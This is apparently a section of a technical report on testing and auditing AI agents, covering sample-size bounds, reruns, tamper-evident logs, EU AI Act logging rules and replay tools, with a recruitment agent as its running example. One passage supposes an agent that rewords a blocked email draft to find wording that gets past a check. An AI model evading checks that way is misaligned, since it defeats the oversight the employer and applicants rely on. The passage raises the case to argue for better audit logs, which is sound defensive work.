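The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks were 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that passed an audit. Over those two years, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved more. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled injected tool faults well, but many did worse when the instruction was reworded. Newer models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately and violated fewer constraints, but on GAIA they were no better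 at telling which of their answers were wrong.

These results come from one harness per benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. The latest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their developers have since released newer ones. The finding that accuracy and reliability can improve at different rates is still a good reason to measure both.

### How clean runs limit the failure rate

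To decide whether to release the agent, the firm needs a testable claim, such as "the agent wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of qualified applicants". Each test case is one qualified applicant, drawn independently from the kinds of application the firm expects. A case fails if the agent marks the applicant as ineligible or prepares a rejection.

Suppose each of n independent cases fails with probability p. The probability of seeing at most k failures is:

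P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

This probability falls as p rises. The value of p at which it equals 5% is the exact upper bound, called the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the bound to software trained by trial and error, distinguishes the two percentages in such a claim. The 1% is the failure rate the firm will tolerate, and the 95% describes how well the test protects against a lucky sample.

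With no failures, only the first term of the sum remains, and the calculation is short:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The firm therefore needs 299 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the requirement becomes:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies it is 473. The same method gives the other numbers in the table.

| Failures observed | Cases needed to show a rate under 1% | Cases needed to show a rate under 5% |
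|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 |
| 3 | 773 | 153 |

When none of the n runs fails, the bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Industrial quality control routinely uses this method, and ASTM, a standards organisation, has published a standard practice for samples that show no defects. The handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, covers exact intervals for cases with few failures or samples.

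A short record without failures is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) criticises the common rule that an agent may act alone after ten approved actions, because ten runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9% at 95% confidence. Taneja and Weber work for a company that makes a competing control, but anyone can check the figure. An agent that fails 25.9% of the time would still pass ten runs in a row about 5% of the time (0.741¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

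The 299-case test is also hard to pass, even for an agent well within the limit. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. Its chance of passing rises to 46% with 773 cases and up to three failures allowed. The shortest test makes sense only if the firm has reason to believe that the agent's failure rate is far below the limit. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the agent would fail the test about one time in four.

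The firm must fix the number of cases and permitted failures before it starts. Suppose it plans for 299 cases, sees one failure and extends the test to 473. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

Testing one version after another has a similar effect. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated a system that went through certification 24 times, with about 30% of its versions exactly at the failure limit. When every version got a fresh test at the 5% level, at least one of those bad versions passed in 23% of the simulations. Halving the permitted error each time reduced this to 1%, but then only 21% of the good versions passed.

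The cases must also be new to the agent's developers. *READY or Not* (2026) used one group of cases to set the rule for which cases an agent may handle alone, froze that rule, and then used a separate set of 375 cases to compute an exact bound. If the recruitment firm rewrites its prompt after studying 299 applications, an error-free rerun on those applications shows mainly that the firm fixed the problems it had seen.

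Finally, the calculation counts only the failures that the grader detects. If the grader misses half of all wrong rejections, the upper bound on their true rate after 299 cases with no detected failures is about 2%.

### Why reruns do not replace new cases

The firm could try to save effort by running 30 applications ten times each. Suppose all 300 runs succeed. If the agent treats a given application the same way every time, the reruns add no information, and success on 30 cases excludes only failure rates above 9.5%.

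The nursing test raises the same problem within each run. It includes 28 licensed nurses, so 11 successful runs yield 308 correct decisions, but all about the same 28 people. The decisions in a run also depend on one reading of the vacancy, so a single misunderstanding could affect all 28.

How much a rerun adds depends on two variances. The variance between tasks, σ_b², arises because some tasks are harder than others. The variance within tasks, σ_w², arises because the agent's result on the same task changes from run to run. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of an average score over n tasks with T runs each:

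σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

Adding tasks reduces the error from variation both between and within tasks, while adding runs per task reduces only the error from variation within tasks. Suppose the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, and the firm has the budget for 400 runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses the balance between the two variances:

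ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

At an ICC of 1, the agent always gets the same result on a given task, so reruns add no information. At an ICC of 0, a rerun is as informative as a new task.

To estimate the ICC, the firm needs at least two runs per case. Suppose it runs ten applications five times each. Eight always succeed, one succeeds three times and one always fails. The variance within a case is p̂(1 − p̂) × 5/4, where p̂ is the share of successful runs and 5/4 corrects for having only five runs. This gives 0.3 for the mixed case and zero for the other nine, so the average is 0.03. The ten success rates have a variance of 0.107. Part of that is run-to-run noise, so the firm subtracts 0.03/5 and gets about 0.101 for the variance between cases. The ICC is then 0.101/(0.101 + 0.03), or 0.77.

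Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* how to convert this into a penalty. Treating R runs per task as independent understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (R − 1) × ICC. In the example that factor is about 4.1, so the 50 runs are equivalent to roughly 12 independent cases. An estimate from ten applications is very rough, but the firm would clearly be wrong to report a sample of 50.

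Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and found a typical intraclass correlation of 0.74. Pooling all the runs as if they were independent made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting results on new problems. The pooled intervals were about twice as wide as necessary for describing results on the same 99 problems, because pooling counts differences in difficulty as chance variation. Mustahsan and colleagues also report a standard error calculated as if all runs were independent, and the firm shouldn't use it for claims about future applicants.

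Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the correct intervals by at most 23% for any model in that experiment. But the problems needed a single answer, and agents that take many steps may vary more between runs. When Mustahsan and colleagues tested agents on the hardest GAIA questions, the ICC was only 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5.

Reruns are still worthwhile when cases are expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per case:

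R = √[(σ_w² / σ_b²) × (cost of a new case / cost of a run)]

With the variances from their experiment, it is worth running each case about four times if a case costs 50 times as much as a run. The firm also needs reruns to measure consistency, which it can't do by running each case once, however many cases it has.

### The cost of a guarantee for a small group

An overall failure rate below 1% doesn't guarantee a low rate for every group of applicants. Suppose 1% of qualified nurses have a foreign licence. A random sample of 299 would contain three on average. If the agent handles all three correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for this group is still 63%. To show a rate below 1% for this group, the firm needs 299 nurses with foreign licences, which would take a random sample of about 29,900 applicants.

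Certifying a group that makes up a share m of all cases takes a total random sample 1/m times the number of cases needed from the group. deVadoss gives an example with a failure limit of 5%, in which the system fails in 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of the total and in 2% of all others. An audit of 400 cases would approve this system 85% of the time. An audit of 1,600 would approve it almost every time, because the larger sample gives stronger evidence that the overall failure rate is low. Certifying the group itself, with an 80% chance that an acceptable system passes, takes 312 cases from the group and therefore 31,200 in total. The example is synthetic, but the arithmetic applies to any random sample.

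The recruitment firm needs far fewer cases if it writes extra applications for the group instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. It would then need 299 clean cases for foreign licences, in addition to the general test. Each further group needs its own cases and adds another chance of a false pass. To keep 95% confidence across five groups together, the firm can test each at 99%, which takes 459 clean cases per group.

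### Cases outside the tested mix

The bound holds only for cases like those in the test, in the same proportions. Suppose the firm tested only typed CVs, but 20% of real applicants send photographs of their documents. If the agent wrongly rejects 1% of applicants with typed CVs and 30% of those who send photographs, its overall failure rate is 6.8%. Adding thousands of typed CVs to the test would not reveal the higher failure rate on photographs.

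The firm also has an incentive to choose an easy mix. In another of deVadoss's simulations, providers could declare any mix of cases. Systems whose true failure rate was above the limit then had a 46% chance of certification, compared with 0.2% when the declared mix was honest. An assessor should therefore ask how the firm chose its cases and compare them with the applications employers receive. Even a fair sample can go out of date. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay experiment, the agents' programs kept only a third of their improvement on flights from the following year.

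Differences between the test procedure and real use also matter. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task in several stages. In its example, evaluators start the agent ten times at each of four stages, and it never gets past any of them. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps all its progress, that number falls to 10. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in real use than it was in the test, which the test can't check.

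A failure rate per case can also be misleadingly reassuring. If an agent wrongly rejects 1% of qualified nurses and its errors are independent, a vacancy with 28 qualified nurses has a 25% chance of at least one wrong rejection.

The firm might answer that a recruiter approves every rejection. If the agent errs in 1% of cases and the recruiter misses 10% of errors, a combined rate of 0.1% assumes that their failures are independent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate components without evidence of independence. An unclear expiry date that misleads the agent could easily mislead the recruiter too, so the firm would have to test them together.

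## What the logs must record

An assessor can check a claim of 299 cases without a failure only if the firm kept a record of all 299. After release, the firm and the employer also need a record of how the agent handled each application. An applicant who complains about a rejection wants to know what happened to their own application, and the agent's average failure rate doesn't show that.

### Evaluation logs and operating logs

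The evaluation log supports a test result, so it must record enough for someone else to regrade each run and, in some cases, replay it. The operating log lets the employer, the firm or an authority trace an event after deployment. The two logs share most of their fields, but the contents of those fields differ.

| Field | Evaluation log | Operating log |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration digest | Identifies the version that earned the result | Shows whether the employer runs the version the firm tested |
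| Task | Task version and a digest of the starting database | Vacancy number and version of the hiring criteria |
| Inputs | Everything the model received | References to the CVs and instructions, with digests |
| Outputs | Every model output, including abandoned plans | Outputs that led to a ranking or an action |
| Tool calls and results | Tool, arguments, returned data | The same |
| External effects | Changes to the test database; messages on the test mail server | Changes to the real database; the mail server's message numbers |
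| Approvals | Each request to the scripted recruiter and the reply | Who approved, when, and what they had in front of them |
| Errors | Crashes, timeouts, retries, blocked calls | The same |
| Grader version | The grading program, or the judge model and its prompt, with the verdict | Needed only if a monitor scores live runs |
| Timestamps | The test's frozen clock and the real time | The real time |

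A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file gives a different digest. The configuration digest covers the prompts, tool definitions, permissions and harness code. It can identify a rented model only by the name and version the supplier reports, so it won't reveal a change the supplier made without updating either.

Harness errors need their own log entries. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the published records of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model supplier's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators had blamed a different agent in 21 of these 26 runs. If the same thing happened partway through ranking applicants for a vacancy, a log without harness errors would make an invented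 ranking look like the model's judgment.

Logs also need to cover the whole run. In 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined more closely, the original fault typically appeared about 18% of the way through. In 72% of these runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and usually no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so these figures are less certain than the crash count, which came from a plain text search.

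The log needs a field for external effects because restarting an agent doesn't undo them. Some frameworks can restore an agent to an earlier point and let it repeat completed actions, including payments. The recruitment agent could email the same people twice after a crash unless the log recorded which messages it had sent.

### An entry from the operating log

Suppose an employer uses the released agent for a nursing post that starts on 1 April 2028, and the agent rejects an applicant whose licence has expired. The entry for the email might look like this, with the digests shortened:

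| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 0314, step 57 |
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Configuration digest | 7c1e…a94f |
| Vacancy | N-208, hiring criteria version 3 |
| Input | CV of applicant A-5521 (digest 3fd0…18b2); licence expiry read as 29 February 2028 |
| Model output | Reject: no licence valid on 1 April 2028 |
| Tool call | Send email to A-5521, rejection template 2 |
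| Approval | Recruiter R-12 at 10:41:30, with the CV and draft email on screen |
| Errors | First attempt timed out after 30 seconds; one retry |
| Result | Accepted by mail server |
| External effect | Mail server message 88412 |
| Previous entry's digest | b82a…07c5 |
| Signature | Made with the logging service's key |

After the timeout, the harness can't determine whether the first attempt went through. The message number lets an auditor check the mail server's own list to see whether it sent one email or two. In an evaluation, the entry would also include the task version, and the last entry of the run would add the grader's version and verdict.

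### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) derives what a log needs from the verdict an auditor has to reach. The verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a rule, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part depends on a separate condition, so a log can meet four of the conditions and still fail to support a verdict.

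| Condition | The auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record; amount of the run missing |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain from the tool back to the person who started the task |
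| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Strength of protection, from none to signed |

Suppose a run of the recruitment agent involves 12 approvals and 12 rejection emails. The log has an entry for every email but none for the approvals, so it covers 50% of the 24 relevant actions. Each email entry keeps three of the five fields an auditor needs, so fidelity is 60%. The rule that approval must come before sending is then undecidable, meaning the auditor can't establish either compliance or a violation. More detail about the emails wouldn't help. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, no number of entries can settle it.

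Lifecycle coverage concerns how separate actions fit together. A check might block the agent's first draft of an email, after which the agent rewords it and the recruiter approves the new version. If the log contains only the approval and the final email, the auditor can't see that a draft was blocked, or tell whether the agent fixed a mistake or found wording that got past the check. Lifecycle coverage is still hard to measure, because a phase missing from the log may have gone unrecorded or may never have happened. Logging the start and end of each phase would help distinguish the two cases.

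The framework applies only to rules that a program can check, such as requiring approval before an email is sent. It can't be used to judge whether a rejection email was respectful. Under the framework, a run is auditable when every main measure meets a threshold, but Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. For the rejection emails, the firm could reasonably demand 100% coverage, since there are few of them and each affects a person.

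### Evidence on current agents

Nobody has measured how many deployed agents meet all five conditions. Nian and colleagues used security as a stand-in, reasoning that a project with basic security gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. They scanned six well-known open-source agent projects for weaknesses. The scanner reported 617 findings and rated 269 (44%) of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. The reasoning is plausible, but the scan did not examine the logs.

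The raw count also warrants caution because only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the same group scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the tool, the newer version's automatic triage classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Only two of the research approaches the group reviewed gave records any protection against tampering, which is more direct evidence of the gap.

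Better logging takes little computing time. Aegis, a program from the same group, intercepts each tool call before it runs and checks it against the rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took at most 23.1 milliseconds longer. At the median, 60 tool calls for a vacancy would add about half a second, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records usually identify the component that acted, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

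When logs are missing, the agents' text can still hold some information about what happened. One recovery method slightly changes the probabilities with which each agent picks its words, which leaves a statistical signature that an auditor with the key can detect. In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods.

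This method would be of little use to the recruitment firm. The firm has one agent, so it rarely needs to know which agent wrote a sentence, and a supplier that rents out a model may not allow changes to the model's word probabilities. The method also can't show whether a recruiter approved an email. All three sets of results come from the group's own tools, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited any system.

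### How hash chains and signatures expose changes

An ordinary database table gives an auditor no way to detect an edited entry. Append-only storage blocks deletion and reordering but leaves the entries without any mathematical link. Hash chains and signatures add that link in five steps:

1. The logging service runs each entry through a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a digest of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same digest.
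2. Each digest also covers the one before it: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where H is the hash function, eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous digest and ‖ means "followed by".
3. Suppose the email in entry 57 left before the recruiter approved it, and someone later changes the approval time in entry 56 to hide this. An auditor who recalculates h₅₆ gets a different digest from the stored one.
4. The forger can replace h₅₆, but h₅₇ depends on the old value, and h₅₈ depends on h₅₇. The forger therefore has to recalculate every later digest.
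5. The logging service signs the latest digest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but a forger without the private key can't sign the recalculated chain.

If the firm holds the private key, it can still rewrite the log and sign it again. To guard against this, the firm can regularly send the latest digest to an outside party, such as the employer or a timestamping service. A rewritten log would no longer match the digests that party holds. The digests also reveal if the last entries were cut off, which checking the chain alone would miss because the remaining entries are still correctly linked.

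A digest or signature protects the log only from the moment it is made. If the firm keeps its log in an editable table for a year and then signs it, the signature cannot show whether anyone changed the log during that year.

None of this shows that an entry was true when the service wrote it. A false approval from a faulty harness also gets a valid digest and signature. An action that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain, because the chain links only entries that exist. For example, if an agent downloaded and ran a script that sends email, a logger that captures only tool calls would record the script but not the messages.

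Whole runs can disappear in the same way. A firm that tests its agent 20 times and hands over only the best run can supply a perfect chain for that run. Registering every run with an outsider before it starts would reveal the other 19 and show whether the firm kept to its planned number of cases.

### The AI Act's rules on logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the text as amended in July 2026, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let deployers monitor the system's operation. These duties start on 2 December 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

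The Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A recruitment firm has to derive its fields from the three purposes. For instance, a substantial modification would be hard to notice from a log without a configuration digest.

How long a record must last depends on what it is:

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
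| Operating log (Article 19) | The provider, if it controls the log | Six months |
| Operating log (Article 26) | The deployer, if it controls the log | Six months |
| Technical file, which includes test logs and signed test reports (Article 18) | The provider | Until 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |

The duty to keep operating logs depends on who controls them. If the provider hosts the agent, it holds most of the log, while the employer may have only the mail server's records. If the agent runs on the employer's machines, the position is largely reversed. The contract should settle who keeps which records, or each side may assume the other has the log. The provider's instructions for use must explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

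Logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If a rejected applicant has a year to bring a discrimination claim under national law, deleting the log after six months could destroy the best evidence for either side. The provider must also give a competent authority access to logs under the provider's control if the authority makes a reasoned request.

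Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not mention hash chains, signatures or any other protection against later changes. Their wording arguably allows a provider to keep its logs in a table that its own staff can edit. An assessor who wants authentic evidence has to ask for more than these articles require.

### ISO/IEC 24970

Standards are meant to supply the missing detail. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have drafted ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the draft covers common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model for logging events, and is meant for use alongside a risk management system.

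According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, the 2025 draft standard called for logging during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Error entries had to include the error message, its severity, the failed operation, and any retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. These entries would cover the crashes that Wang and colleagues found had led to answers no agent had written. An annex offered a sample data structure, but the draft didn't require a fixed format, so two firms could follow it and still produce logs that need different software to read.

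National standards bodies voted on that draft between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that it had become a final draft by June 2026, and StandICT.eu still lists it as one. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, went to members of the European standards body CEN for comment in May 2026. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one connects it to the articles of the AI Act.

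Following the draft ISO/IEC 24970 can help the firm organise its logs, but it doesn't yet bring a presumption of conformity. The European Commission will first review the published European standards against the Act, according to its *General FAQ*.

### Personal data in logs

A complete operating log of the recruitment agent would hold CVs, licence details, reasons for rejection and the names of recruiters. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

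The evaluation log is easier to deal with if the test applicants are invented, because the firm can then keep every CV in full for ten years. The difficulty returns if the firm tests on real applications to get a realistic mix of cases. The GDPR then requires a formal agreement before the firm sends that data to an outside processor. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this includes hosted evaluation services. The paper's open-source tool runs its fixed metrics on the user's own server, but its model judges still contact outside services. A firm that wants a model to judge rankings of real applicants therefore needs an agreement with the judge's supplier or a judge it can run itself.

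For operating logs, Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction, encryption, restricted access and storing digests in place of content. They don't establish which of these preserve enough information for an audit. Each has a drawback in the recruitment example.

A firm that records selectively has to guess which questions an auditor will ask. If it records the licence expiry date that the agent read but not the rest of the CV, an auditor can check whether the rejection followed the licence rule, but not whether the agent misread the CV or treated two equally qualified applicants differently.

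A CV is easier to delete if the log holds only its digest and the CV itself stays in the applicant database with its own deletion date. While the CV exists, an auditor can confirm that it is the document the agent read. Deleting it leaves the hash chain intact because the chain never contained the CV. However, the auditor can then no longer check the agent's reading, so the employer needs to keep the CV for as long as a dispute is likely.

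A digest of a short, predictable value, such as a licence number, gives less privacy than it seems to, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a long random value before hashing, and storing that value separately, prevents this. Even then, the digest may still count as personal data as long as someone can link it to the applicant.

Logging approvals raises a similar problem for the recruiters. Nannini and colleagues note that recruitment agents engage Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A log entry with a name and a time shows that a recruiter clicked "approve", but not that they considered the case. Recording how long each CV was open would be better evidence, but it would also let the employer monitor its recruiters minute by minute.

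## Reproducing a result and proving one that cannot be rerun

A complete log lets an assessor check what happened in the firm's tests. The assessor may also want to know whether rerunning the tests would give the same result, and whether the result holds for applications the firm didn't write. People call all three checks "reproducing" a result, but each verifies something different.

### Replay, rerun and replication

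| Check | What the assessor does with the nursing test | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Feeds the recorded model outputs and tool results back through the harness and grader | The recorded steps lead to the recorded database changes, emails and verdict |
| Rerun | Runs the same configuration on the same applications, with new model calls | The pass rate is repeatable, within the margin expected from chance |
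| Replication | Tests the agent on new applications, perhaps with another grader | The finding extends beyond the firm's own cases |

A replay makes no new calls to the model, so it works even if the model never gives the same answer twice. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists what a replay requires. The task, starting state, code and settings must be the same as in the original run, and the harness must respond to the same input in the same way. The record must contain every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. Before the replay software returns a recorded answer, it must also check that the request matches the recorded one. Otherwise, a changed harness could send a request about one nurse and receive the recorded answer about another.

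Software can make this record at the network connection, outside the agent's own code. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that intercepts everything an agent exchanges with outside services. During a replay, agrepl blocks all outgoing traffic and returns the recorded responses. Across 250 replays of five workloads, it achieved the maximum fidelity score of 1.0, and the median time per step fell by 98.3%. However, if the agent calls its model over the network, the model's answers also come from the recording. The perfect score therefore shows that the recorder works but does not measure how consistently the agent behaves.

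An assessor can use a replay to check whether the firm's grader gives the recorded verdict on the recorded run, and the firm can use one to test repairs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that takes part of a run from the record and executes the rest live with new code. If a fault in the harness let the agent send an email before approval, the firm could keep the recorded model outputs and run only the repaired approval code. In a trial on six recorded failures, with simulated model calls, the replay tests always failed on faulty code and passed on repaired or harmlessly changed code.

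A forged log can also replay perfectly, so *Proof of Execution* (2026) treats a successful replay only as evidence that the log is internally consistent. The assessor still needs the signatures and the comparison with the mail server's own list.

The assessor also has to decide what counts as a match. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) used two methods to reconstruct failed runs from AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps. The methods differed greatly in how many replays passed a strict comparison of the printed text. Most of that difference disappeared when the comparison covered only the database changes and the task checker's result. A replay of the nursing test could print a message in a different format and still leave every record correct.

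In a rerun, the model makes new decisions, so the choice of what to compare matters even more. Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs on invented financial cases in *Replayable Financial Agents*. Across three runs of each case, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 to handle faulty data reached the same decision on 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. On three compliance cases, however, an agent built on GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order in all eight runs but reached different decisions.

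One of the data cases involved a trade with a negative price. All three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool for escalating the case to a person. The runs may not even have agreed on "quarantine", because the software recorded that label whenever it couldn't find a decision in the agent's output. Similarly, if the recruitment agent rejected the same nurse in every rerun, the firm would need to check whether the agent had opened the licence document each time.

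As with pass^k, an agent looks less consistent the more times it is run. In Khatchadourian's study, the local models had eight runs per case and the hosted ones had three, so their consistency figures aren't directly comparable.

A replication can give a different result without contradicting the original. Suppose the firm reports no failures in 299 cases, and an assessor then finds two in 299 new ones. If the agent's true failure rate is 0.5%, the chance of getting the firm's result is about 22%, and the chance of getting the assessor's is about 25%. The new result therefore doesn't suggest that the firm faked the old one, but it weakens the claim that the rate is below 1%. With two failures, that claim would need 628 cases, and the two sets together contain only 598.

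### Why the same agent doesn't repeat itself

Random sampling of tokens is the best-known cause of variation, but the reruns at temperature 0 showed that removing it doesn't eliminate variation. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) identifies this as one reason hosted models vary even at temperature 0. The recruitment agent's output can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the same server.

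*Causal Agent Replay* found that a local model repeated its output exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, the number that starts a random number generator. But Khatchadourian ran local models at temperature 0 with the same seed, and GPT-OSS 20B still changed its decision on 14% of compliance cases.

Suppliers also change hosted models. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, treats the same prompt run a month later as a new experiment and doesn't guarantee exact replay of remote model calls. Live websites change as well. If the recruitment agent looks up licences in a public register, a nurse's licence that is valid during the firm's test may have expired by the assessor's rerun.

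The clock, which the nursing test freezes, can cause the same problem even when no website is involved. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a replay system with a strict mode for finding code that depends on the clock. A component that reads the real clock passes the ordinary replay but fails the strict one, which identifies the event that caused the failure.

### How ContractBench controls its runs

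*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) combines most of the available remedies. Its 33 tasks test whether agents respect conditions attached to what a tool returns. For example, a download link may expire after 30 seconds, or a server may reject a security token if the agent changes a single character of it.

| Control | What ContractBench does | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Requests each model by a fixed identifier and stores the identifier with the result | The supplier may change or retire the model behind the name |
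| Containers | Uses Harbor, a framework that runs agents in isolated packages of software | The hardware and software of a hosted model |
| Simulated services | Gives each task a small web server that follows fixed rules | Real services may respond differently |
| Virtual clock | Lets links expire in simulated time | Each run also has a limit of 600 real seconds |
| Seeds | Fix the order of resources, the content of tokens and small timing differences | The model's own choices |
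| Trace hashes | Store a SHA-256 digest of each run | Two digests can reveal a difference but not its location or cause |

The simulated servers are better suited to reruns than a list of recorded tool responses. A recording works in a replay because the agent's requests don't change. In a rerun, the agent may make a new request, and Khatchadourian warns that the experiment then needs a rule for calls without a recorded answer. In the nursing test, a fresh copy of the database can answer any query, so the firm should save the database as well as its answers.

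A seed can support either a rerun or a limited replication. The same template and seed always produce the same ContractBench task, while a new seed produces a new version with different tokens and timing. The firm could also use a new seed to generate new names and licence dates. That would catch an agent tuned to the old applications, but every version would still contain only the kinds of case the firm had thought of.

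With the controls in place, 86.6% of 733 combinations of model and task were identical across runs, and most of the rest involved tasks with tight time limits. This figure seems to describe matching outcomes rather than matching steps, because the paper breaks the variation down by reward. Several models also failed almost every task, and their repeated failures count toward the 86.6%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the virtual clock excludes network delays and the irregular behaviour of real services. Under those conditions, a timeout could lead the recruitment agent to send a second rejection email, so the firm would need to run some tests in real time. Evaluating all 38 models, however, cost only about $200 in fees, so an outside group could easily afford to repeat it.

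If the firm wants others to rerun its tests, its evaluation log also needs the container's digest and the seed. The manifest in *PACE* (2026) includes both. *PACE* replays stored model outputs and reports any rerun with new model calls separately, as a non-deterministic replication.

If the assessor has the model's weights, rerunning part of a run may be enough. In *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) generated a 792-token answer with Llama 3 in 32.13 seconds. Checking its last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, about a twelfth of the time, because the checker can feed in the earlier tokens instead of generating them. Several checkers can each test random segments. If two of 20 segments are false and ten checkers independently test two each, they have an 89% chance of finding at least one false segment. The method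 requires everyone to use the same hardware and software, which rules out most hosted models.

### Proving the score of a secret model

Often an outsider can't rerun the test. The recruitment firm's supplier keeps its weights secret, and the firm may want to keep its test applications secret so that nobody can tune an agent to them. An assessor could send prompts to the supplier's server, but couldn't tell whether the server was running the model the firm had tested.

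South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed a cryptographic solution. A zkSNARK is a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, which anyone can check without seeing its secret inputs. In this case the secret inputs are the model's weights. The method has five steps:

1. The provider converts the model into a circuit, a long list of equations that hold only if every step of the computation is correct. This produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
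2. The provider runs the model on the test set in the usual way and saves each input and output.
3. For each pair, the provider computes a proof that the secret weights turn this input into this output. The proof includes a digest of the weights, so an outsider can see that every answer came from the same model.
4. The provider publishes the proofs, either as a bundle or combined into one proof of the overall score.
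5. Later, a user who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that it came from a model with the same digest.

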